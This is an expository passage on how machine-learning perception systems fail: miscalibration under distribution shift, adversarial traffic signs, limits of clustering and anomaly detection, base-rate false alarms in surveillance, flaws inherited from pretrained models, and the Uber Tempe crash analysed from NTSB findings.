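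The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number before softmax. Dividing 6, 2 and 1 by 2 lowers the top probability from 97.6 to 82.1 per cent. Engineers choose the divisor using familiar data, so it corrects the confidence for that kind of data. In this study it reduced the error on clean images but left the error under grade 3 cloud practically unchanged, at 40 points for the specialised encoders. The benefit of discarding the least confident tenth of the answers also shrank to zero as the images got worse.

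Other methods may do better. *TrustMix* (2026) presents one that engineers also tune only on familiar images. On heavily distorted versions of three standard image collections, the method had the lowest or joint-lowest calibration error of those compared. With better calibration, an operator would know that the model is unreliable in such conditions, though the model would still not recognise the object.

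### The Air Force experiment

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that was overconfident. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had performed well under perfect conditions. It first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". If every prediction carried that confidence, the calibration error would be 65 percentage points. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

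These figures come from spoken remarks. Defense One does not give the number of images, define accuracy or explain how the program calculated its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the remarks do not establish which change caused the errors. The results from Atlanta make the angle a plausible main cause. The original report describes a test of an experimental program, although a later article in Military Times places the 25 per cent "in real conditions".

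Mary Cummings, quoted in the same Defense One report, traces such failures to training data with too many examples from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can fill these gaps by filming more pedestrians, but militaries may have plenty of satellite or drone imagery and little else, and they cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Many militaries therefore add artificial images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a large set of simulated military vehicles improved a detector that had few real examples. However, artificial images introduce another distribution shift, so models trained on them often perform worse on real images.

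### The "Known Unknowns" argument

Seven months before Simpson's remarks, Holland Michel (2021) argued in *Known Unknowns*, a report published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that war makes such failures inevitable. According to the report, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to those used in its development in order to work as intended. War interferes with all of these, because smoke or damage can degrade a sensor, the surroundings change quickly, and an enemy has reason to supply false data. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes the report's claim that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample of data used to build and verify a system.

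From this, Holland Michel concludes that such systems' failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Users know that a system will fail but not how. Popular Science gives the example of a system with an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators standing close together for people. If this never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to suspect the system until after the shooting. The article also describes a sales video from October 2020 in which an executive praised a targeting algorithm for distinguishing military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

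The argument depends on how badly models handle unfamiliar data, and large pretrained models have improved on this. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulations, driving models that used features from these pretrained models succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time even when three conditions changed at once, while all the driving models without them succeeded less than 50 per cent of the time. BLIP-2 gave the best average result but took about 2.4 seconds per decision, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Two faster networks, DINO and CLIP, did nearly as well. Calibration can also remain good on unfamiliar data. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points for an unmodified vision-language model on four image collections that differ from the usual ones, including sketches and artistic renditions.

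It is less clear that these models cope with data that are truly new to them. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, using an enormous collection that may already have included most of the images researchers treat as unfamiliar when testing it. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that retraining CLIP models without the images that most resembled the test images reduced their performance only slightly. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that this removes only close matches, so if the test consists of sketches, for example, other sketches could remain in the training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that more varied training data improved results on an unseen style of image, but models that had seen similar examples still did better.

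The most relevant test for weapons uses images that no public model can have learned from. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 3,316 frames from a non-public European data set, filmed in snowy Norway and in milder conditions in France. The frames included tanks, armoured vehicles, civilian cars and people, some partly hidden by trees. The detectors had been trained on civilian images and only had to find people and vehicles, not distinguish a tank from a van. The best one reached an average precision of just under 30 per cent. Further training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial.

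Their detectors were mostly compact models suited to real-time use, so the largest models may do better. But Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even large pretrained models perform worse on unfamiliar data, particularly in specialised fields. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that leading vision models can fail catastrophically on images of objects taken from unusual angles, which is close to what happened in the Air Force experiment.

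UNIDIR's report is right that some distribution shift is inevitable in war, but how much harm it does depends heavily on the model and its training data. "Impossible to anticipate" goes too far for broad types of failure, because darkness, steep angles and small objects seen from the air repeatedly cause trouble, and developers can test for them. The phrase fits individual errors better, such as the radiators, and to some extent the choice between models. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their encoders by calibration on clean images and again under grade 3 cloud. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), so the best-calibrated model in an ordinary test may be among the worst in bad weather.

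### Adversarial examples

An opponent can create a distribution shift on purpose by altering an input so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still recognise it easily. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The alteration can be very small because an image contains so many numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528, and a tiny change to each, in the direction that raises the loss, can add up to a large change in the model's scores. People do not notice such changes, so the model must be using patterns that people ignore.

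Experiments on training support this explanation. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Zhu, who trained an image classifier on adversarial examples and found that it came to rely more on shape and less on texture. Visible changes can also mislead a model. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple. A recognition model classified the apple as an iPod, giving the written word more weight than the fruit's shape and colour.

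Many laboratory studies have altered traffic signs with stickers or printed posters. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on four unnamed vehicle models from leading brands in the United States. They used published methods for making stop signs and 25 mph signs undetectable. They first reproduced the methods on academic models, with success rates close to or above the original ones, so poor reproduction does not explain their results on the vehicles.

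On the commercial vehicles, 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Against certain functions, however, an altered sign worked every time, including in one case where the original paper had reported a success rate below 20 per cent.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a memory in the vehicles' software. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign and its location until the car has passed. A sticker meant to hide a sign must therefore work every time the system could detect the sign. If the system has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, and the sticker has a 90 per cent chance of hiding it each time, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Successive frames are actually similar,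 so the chances are not independent and the true figure would differ.

The same memory makes it easier to fool a car into registering a sign that does not exist, because one false detection is enough. With a 10 per cent chance of success at each of the 20 moments, a fake sign would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues tested only sign-hiding attacks on the vehicles and studied fake signs mathematically, so the low success rate on the road does not show that commercial cars resist fake signs equally well. The same memory could also make a car more likely to register an ordinary billboard as a speed limit sign if the two look alike, with no attacker involved.

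## How do unsupervised methods fail when no right answer was given?

An unsupervised algorithm has a numerical goal, such as grouping nearby points or copying its input accurately, and it can reach that goal perfectly and still produce something useless. Without labels, people can judge an output only against a purpose, for instance that each group of laser points should be one road user. The algorithm is never given that purpose, and engineers can only approximate it through the distance measures, formulas and training data they choose.

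### Grouping laser points into objects

*Lisco* (2017), a paper on grouping lidar points into objects, defines a common clustering method with two settings, a distance threshold and a minimum number of points:

1. The software removes points on the ground, which would otherwise connect the objects standing on it.
2. It links any two points that are no further apart than the threshold.
3. It treats all points connected by a chain of links as one cluster.
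4. It discards clusters with fewer points than the minimum as noise.

None of these steps refers to cars or people, so objects have to be separated using a distance threshold instead of knowledge of where each one ends. *A Technical Survey and Evaluation of Traditional Point Cloud Clustering Methods* (2021) uses 0.5 metres as a compromise, because a larger threshold groups neighbouring objects together and a smaller one works poorly on parts of objects that have few points.

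The maximum gap allowed between lidar points in the same object is harder to set at long range because the laser beams spread out. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, points on a surface facing the sensor are 0.07 metres apart at a distance of 20 metres, but about 0.35 metres apart at 100 metres. A maximum gap of 0.3 metres therefore splits a truck 100 metres away into fragments. If these have too few points, the software discards them and misses the truck. A maximum gap of 0.5 metres keeps the truck whole, but it also merges a person with a parked car 0.4 metres away. *A Divide-and-Merge Point Cloud Clustering Algorithm for LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation* (2021) calls splitting an object over-segmentation and merging several objects under-segmentation.

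A threshold just under 0.4 metres would handle both cases correctly, but only while the truck is within about 115 metres. Beyond that, points on the truck are further apart than the person and the parked car. *Adaptive Denoising-Enhanced LiDAR Odometry for Degeneration Resilience in Diverse Terrains* (2023) adjusts the threshold to the distance of the points, which works if the person is near and the truck is far away. If the person and the parked car are also 120 metres away, the gap between them is smaller than the gaps between points on a single surface. No distance threshold can then separate the person from the car without also splitting the truck into several objects, so the software needs other evidence, such as a camera image.

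### Kleinberg's theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have all of these properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the clusters.
- Richness: for every way of dividing the points into clusters, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: the clusters stay the same if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart.

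Richness, scale invariance and consistency conflict. By richness, the method must put all the points in one cluster for some set of distances A, and in two clusters for some other set B. If we shrink all the distances in B by the same factor until the largest is smaller than the smallest distance in A, scale invariance requires the method to still make two clusters. But we can get exactly the same distances by moving the points in A closer together. Since those points all belong to one cluster in A, consistency requires the method to make one cluster, which is a contradiction.

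Kleinberg's theorem rules out a clustering method with all three properties, so engineers must choose which to give up, but it does not imply that clustering must fail in a car. A fixed threshold in metres gives up scale invariance and keeps the other two. This does little harm, because a lidar measures real distances and people are about the same size in every scene. The split truck and the merged person result from sparse points and a poor threshold, not from the theorem.

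Later work questions whether the three properties are reasonable. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) argues against consistency because moving the points of a cluster closer together unevenly can create new clusters inside it. The paper also notes that slightly weaker versions of richness and consistency are compatible with scale invariance. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) shows that a version of k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, has all three original properties if the gaps between clusters are wide enough. The paper notes that these gaps are very large, so the result does not cover a person standing beside a parked car.

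### Autoencoders

A common type of anomaly detector is the autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an input *x* into a few numbers, and its decoder turns these into a copy *x̂*. Training on normal data reduces the reconstruction error:

error = (1/*n*) · Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

Here *n* is the number of values in the input. A few numbers cannot describe every possible input, so the autoencoder has to rely on patterns in the normal data. Engineers assume that it will copy anomalies badly, so they set an alarm for large errors.

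*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that the assumption that autoencoders copy abnormal data poorly can fail completely. Its simplest example uses pairs of values that are always equal. Suppose these are readings from two wheel-speed sensors, between 0 and 130 km/h. Because the readings are equal, the autoencoder can store one number and output it twice. If both sensors then report 900 km/h, the error is zero. If they report 50 and 52, the copy is 51 and 51 and the error is 1, so a small disagreement gets a higher anomaly score than an impossible speed. The autoencoder has learned that the readings agree, but its training goal did not require it to learn which speeds are possible.

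More complex networks can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for an image that it copied well but that looked like none of these digits. They found one with an error of 0.014, whereas the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether the problem appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and in some runs it disappeared in one round of training and came back in the next. A developer who has only normal data cannot accurately judge whether a detector will miss future anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for such images before using a detector.

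### Density models

A density model learns a function *p*(*x*) that is meant to be high for inputs like the training data and low for others. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether a low value indicates unfamiliar data. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

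Glow, a density model trained on CIFAR-10 images, averaged 3.46 bits per colour value on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on images of house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which makes a typical house-number image about 2^3300 times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Images of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all. Two other types of density model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, and averaging five copies of Glow did not fix this. A camera monitor based on such a model could rate a uniformly grey view, such as thick fog, as more normal than a clear street.

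A density model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a high likelihood but does not generate them. A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands on heads 60 per cent of the time, the likeliest sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, which is about 10^70 times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet it will practically never occur, because it is only one sequence and an enormous number of others have roughly 600 heads. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation for density models (OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data). Simple images can have a high density but occupy so little volume that their total probability is negligible.

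Nalisnick and colleagues point out that house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. Making an image greyer was enough to raise its likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) gives a more general explanation. If P is the distribution of familiar data and Q that of unfamiliar data, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is

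E_P[log *p*] − E_Q[log *p*] = D(Q‖*p*) − D(P‖*p*) + H(Q) − H(P)

D measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. Detection requires the left side to be positive. Better training may not achieve this, because even when D(P‖*p*) is small, H(Q) − H(P) can make the left side negative if the familiar data are much more varied than the unfamiliar data.

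Researchers have proposed many corrections. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always had the highest likelihoods, so it adjusts each image's score for complexity. Likelihood ratios compare the likelihood the model gives an image with the likelihood from a second model of more general data. Typicality tests check whether an image's score is close to the usual scores for training images, not just high. Kamkari and colleagues accept an image as familiar only if its likelihood is high and the model allows it to vary in enough directions.

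*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares several corrections on ten pairs of image collections. The table shows three pairs, with the familiar collection named first. Each figure is the probability that a random familiar image is scored as more normal than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Animals and vehicles / house numbers | Animals and vehicles / faces | Handwritten digits / clothing |
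|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Typicality test | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Each of the five older corrections that Kim and Yoon tested did worse than guessing on at least one of the ten pairs. Their own method never scored below 0.92. It uses a network pretrained on ImageNet to measure how closely an image resembles the training images, adds more noise to images that resemble them less, and then calculates the likelihood.

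Measuring this resemblance worked about as well without the density model. Kim and Yoon also got similar results when they gave the density model only the noise, without the image. Most of the useful information therefore came from the pretrained network, whose training on labelled photographs had taught it which differences people consider important. Other corrections also depend on human judgement. As *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) points out, likelihood ratios need a stand-in for unfamiliar data, and that stand-in reflects somebody's idea of what is unfamiliar.

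*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect density model would not remove the need for such judgement, because densities depend on how the data are expressed. Suppose speeds on a road are spread evenly between 10 and 100 km/h, so every speed has the same density. If the same journeys are recorded as the time needed to travel 100 kilometres, which ranges from 1 to 10 hours, the density at 10 hours is only a hundredth of the density at 1 hour. A detector that flags low densities would pick out the slowest drivers when the journeys are recorded as times and nobody when they are recorded as speeds, although both formats contain the same information.

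### Right for the wrong reasons

Anomaly detectors can also find real anomalies by using the wrong features, much as supervised models use shortcuts. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found the effect in every detector it examined, though it took a different form in each. Combining the detectors reduced it.

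*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that finds defects in factory products by comparing photographs of them with photographs of flawless ones. It missed 4 per cent of the defects in testing. When the researchers shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths the transitions between pixels, it missed 26 per cent. Much of the detector's score had come from fine pixel noise all over the image, which the smoother photographs no longer contained. PatchCore, a more advanced detector, also got worse, though less severely. Blurring the images first restored most of the performance of both detectors. A manufacturer that updates the image processing in a car's camera could run into the same problem, even if the new images look better to people.

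### Searching a population for suspects

As in the town with few military vehicles, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if its targets are rare. Suppose an intelligence service searches the records of 1,000,000 people for 100 real targets. Its software detects 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
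| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other people | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged people are real targets, or just under 1 per cent. In general, if a share π of the population are targets, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

To make half the flags correct in this example, the service would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A second check with the same error rates would leave 98 targets and about 100 other people, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. The mistakes would probably not be independent if both checks used the same phone records, because both could flag a person with an unusual but innocent pattern of calls.

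Tests can hide this problem if they contain too many anomalies. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticises public test collections for this. In some, anomalies make up more than half of the test data, while in most real settings the probability of an anomaly is only slightly above zero.

The example's 99 per cent detection rate is also generous, because it can be measured only on people already known to be targets, who may differ from those nobody has found. An unsupervised detector picks out unusual people, whether or not they are hostile. A courier or a doctor may have much stranger movements than a fighter who stays at home.

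### Flaws in shared pretrained models

A flaw in one self-supervised pretrained model can spread to many applications built on it. According to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025), it is now standard practice to build programs for different tasks, such as classifying images and estimating depth, on the same public pretrained model. *S2Planner* (2026), for example, builds a driving planner on DINOv3, an image model trained on 1.7 billion images without manual labels.

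Waymo adapts one foundation model into the driver, the simulator that tests it and the "critic" that is meant to detect bad driving. If the foundation model represented some kind of scene badly, the driver might handle it wrongly and the critic might fail to detect the mistake. This is a possible weakness, not a reported fault. Waymo's validation layer still checks the driver's planned paths.

Kauffmann and colleagues traced several errors to pretrained models. They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a public model pretrained on medical images and their captions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on scans with and without COVID-19, was 88.6 per cent. It classified every scan from one of the two data sources correctly, but wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the COVID-free scans from the other. There were only 25 of those COVID-free scans, so the percentage is imprecise.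 An analysis of PubMedCLIP showed that it treated scans as similar if they had similar writing on them, and the classifier apparently inherited this.

The flaws depended on the method of pretraining. CLIP is trained on captions, so any writing in an image is useful in training. When the researchers added a logo to every photograph in a test on types of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. The accuracy of one built on SimCLR, which learns to match two cropped versions of the same photograph, hardly changed. But SimCLR and a similar model, Barlow Twins, had learned to rely on people in the middle of photographs, because a person visible in both versions is enough to match them. On photographs of fish that also showed people, accuracy with Barlow Twins fell from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent, while that of a supervised network of the same design fell from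 86.2 to 84.2 per cent.

Further training reduces such flaws but does not always remove them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, tested how well image encoders record the colours in a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The encoder in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, began as a separate pretrained model called SigLIP2. A simple readout network could recover 47 per cent of the cells from the original SigLIP2's output, where guessing would give 33 per cent. It could recover 55 per cent after the developers had trained the encoder as part of Qwen3-VL. Several of the areas where the encoder lost detail were in similar places before and after this training. Coloured grids are very different from street scenes, but Waymo (2026) also says that vision-language models lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own.

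*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognise objects in usual pairings, such as a dog with a frisbee, and unusual ones, such as a dog with a spoon. Scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower for unusual pairings across five families of models, including self-supervised ones. More pretraining data did not narrow the gap, and larger models narrowed it but did not close it. A training method that pastes unlikely objects together reduced the gap by at most 1.6 points on real photographs.

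The choice of unlabelled images also affects which tasks a model does well. *DINOv3* (2025) compared pretraining on raw images with pretraining on images selected by clustering. The selected images raised accuracy at identifying plant and animal species from 70.1 to 81.3 per cent but barely changed results on ImageNet, so a developer who checked only ImageNet would have missed the difference. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) attributes such uneven results to a mismatch between the goal of pretraining and the later task. In its tests on prostate scans, improvements were larger when the two matched more closely.

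Applications inherit a pretrained model's strengths as well as its flaws. *The Constant Eye* (2026) changed the appearance of driving scenes and compared the features that two image models extracted from them. DINOv3's features stayed stable, while those of VoVNet, an image network used in an existing driving planner, became fragmented and noisy. Repairs to a pretrained model can also carry over to applications. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and the truck classifier's accuracy on photographs with added logos returned to 85.0 per cent. They recommend correcting the pretrained model, because otherwise every application built on it needs its own repair. However, retraining such models is expensive, so a known flaw may remain in use for a long time.

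## How does a wrong output become a dangerous action?

A wrong output does harm only when another part of the system acts on it, and that part often follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. In two well-documented crashes of self-driving cars, errors in perception or prediction caused serious harm partly because of such rules. One rule was meant to keep the car from braking hard for objects that were not there, and the other was meant to move it out of traffic after a collision.

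### The Tempe crash

The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, was pushing her bicycle across Mill Avenue on the evening of 18 March 2018, at a place without a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

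| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
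| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car reported no sensor failure, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's lane, so that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The safety driver took the wheel at 0.02 seconds, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

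### Learned errors and written rules

The NTSB does not say which parts of the software Uber had trained and which it had programmed. Sorting objects into classes from sensor data is a typical task for supervised learning, so the changing classifications were almost certainly learned errors. The NTSB describes the later steps as features of the design, which suggests that engineers wrote them as rules:

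- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.
- It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane.
- It treated an unknown object as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.
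- In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second.
- After that second, it braked hard only if this could prevent the collision, not to soften it.

The rule about earlier positions explains why the prediction kept returning to "stationary". Software needs at least two positions to calculate a velocity:

*v* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it was left with only one recorded position for her. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. The woman was walking across the road, and her past positions would have shown this whatever class the software gave her.

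After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. When Uber later ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash, it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber had also made other changes by then, so the simulation does not show how much each change contributed.

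Uber had introduced the one-second pause out of concern that false alarms could make the cars brake or swerve violently. The pause applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The car covered about 19 metres during that second. Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because at 5 m/s³ the braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber later removed the pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften a collision, and raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³. By a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes, these changes together would have lowered the impact speed from 39 to about 23 mph.

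The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not rank competing commands from the two systems. The NTSB's main report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes Volvo's simulations of how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

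### The safety driver

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch both the road and the automated system. She was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip, and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. About 6 seconds before the impact, she looked down for 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

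The software's design still matters even though the driver was inattentive. Uber relied on her to act during the one-second pause, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The NTSB cites consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures and become less attentive as failures become rarer. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

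### Detection thresholds

Uber suppressed braking out of concern about false alarms, and the same concern applies to any detector that discards boxes below a confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, while raising it makes the car miss more real objects. If a shadow scores 0.45 and a pedestrian in poor light scores 0.40, any threshold low enough to keep the pedestrian also keeps the shadow. Better training can fix this by giving the pedestrian a higher score than the shadow.

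Even a very low error rate per frame can be too high for a car. Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second and reports an obstacle that does not exist in 1 of 100,000 frames:

10 × 3,600 / 100,000 = 0.36 false alarms an hour

False alarms occur once every 2 hours and 47 minutes of driving. If each one triggered the brakes, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would brake unnecessarily 3,600 times a day.

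Such braking is called phantom braking, and it also affects ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems. Cummings writes that nobody knows how to prevent it or what causes the false detections behind it, although there is some evidence that shadows do, and a low sun may dazzle the sensors. When she wrote, Tesla faced class actions over phantom braking in the United States and Australia.

Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the one-second pause. But by then it had also changed other parts of the software, and it was testing only at speeds of up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a car can do without such a pause at 45 mph.

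### Errors in successive frames

One remedy is to brake only if the detector reports an obstacle in two consecutive frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, and the chance of a false alarm in each were 1 in 100,000, the chance of two in a row would be 1 in 10 billion. At 36,000 frames an hour, that would happen about once in 278,000 hours, or nearly 32 years, of continuous driving.

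But errors in successive frames are correlated. A tenth of a second later, the shadow is still on the road and the model has the same weights, so it is likely to repeat the mistake. Suppose each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of recurring in the next frame. False alarms then come in runs of ten on average, and waiting for a second frame before braking rules out only a tenth of the runs. With the same overall error rate, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every 31 hours of driving.

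Failures to detect or correctly classify an object persist in the same way. The software in Tempe failed to recognise a pedestrian for 5.6 seconds, which would be 56 frames at ten frames a second. If it had an independent 50% chance of recognising her in each frame, it would fail 56 times in a row about once in 72 quadrillion attempts. The errors far more likely had a common cause, since the woman, her bicycle and the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

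A car also keeps moving while its software waits for more frames. At 45 mph, it travels 2 metres between frames and 20 metres in a second. Uber's one-second pause was in effect a long wait for confirmation, and it delayed the response to real hazards as well as false ones.

### Four kinds of crash

Drawing on her earlier analysis of crash reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cummings sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four categories:

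| Category | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | The car responds badly to something another road user does |
| Missed detections | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate, or drives into floodwater |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car senses the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for instance around a bicycle |

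According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the two smaller categories, and the others emerged once the cars were on public roads. Her planning category also covers illegal manoeuvres that don't cause a crash, such as passing stopped school buses, which led Waymo to recall its software.

Cummings bases the largest category on the inference that a car hit from behind had braked for something that did not exist. She points out that collisions from behind make up only about 30 per cent of crashes involving human drivers, against 50 per cent for self-driving cars. But a larger share does not have to mean more collisions. Suppose a group of drivers has ten crashes, and in three of them another vehicle hits them from behind. If they then avoid four of the other seven, the share rises to 50 per cent, but the number of collisions from behind is still three.

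*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021), which Cummings cites for the human figure, avoids this problem by counting collisions per mile. It compares California crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020 with recordings from the cars of ordinary drivers. Other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, and human-driven cars 3.6 times. For Waymo, the difference is smaller when the surroundings are similar. The rate was 10.4 for Waymo in Mountain View and 7.6 for human drivers in business and industrial areas, and the uncertainty ranges for the two overlap. Cruise's rate in downtown San Francisco was clearly higher, at 43.6.

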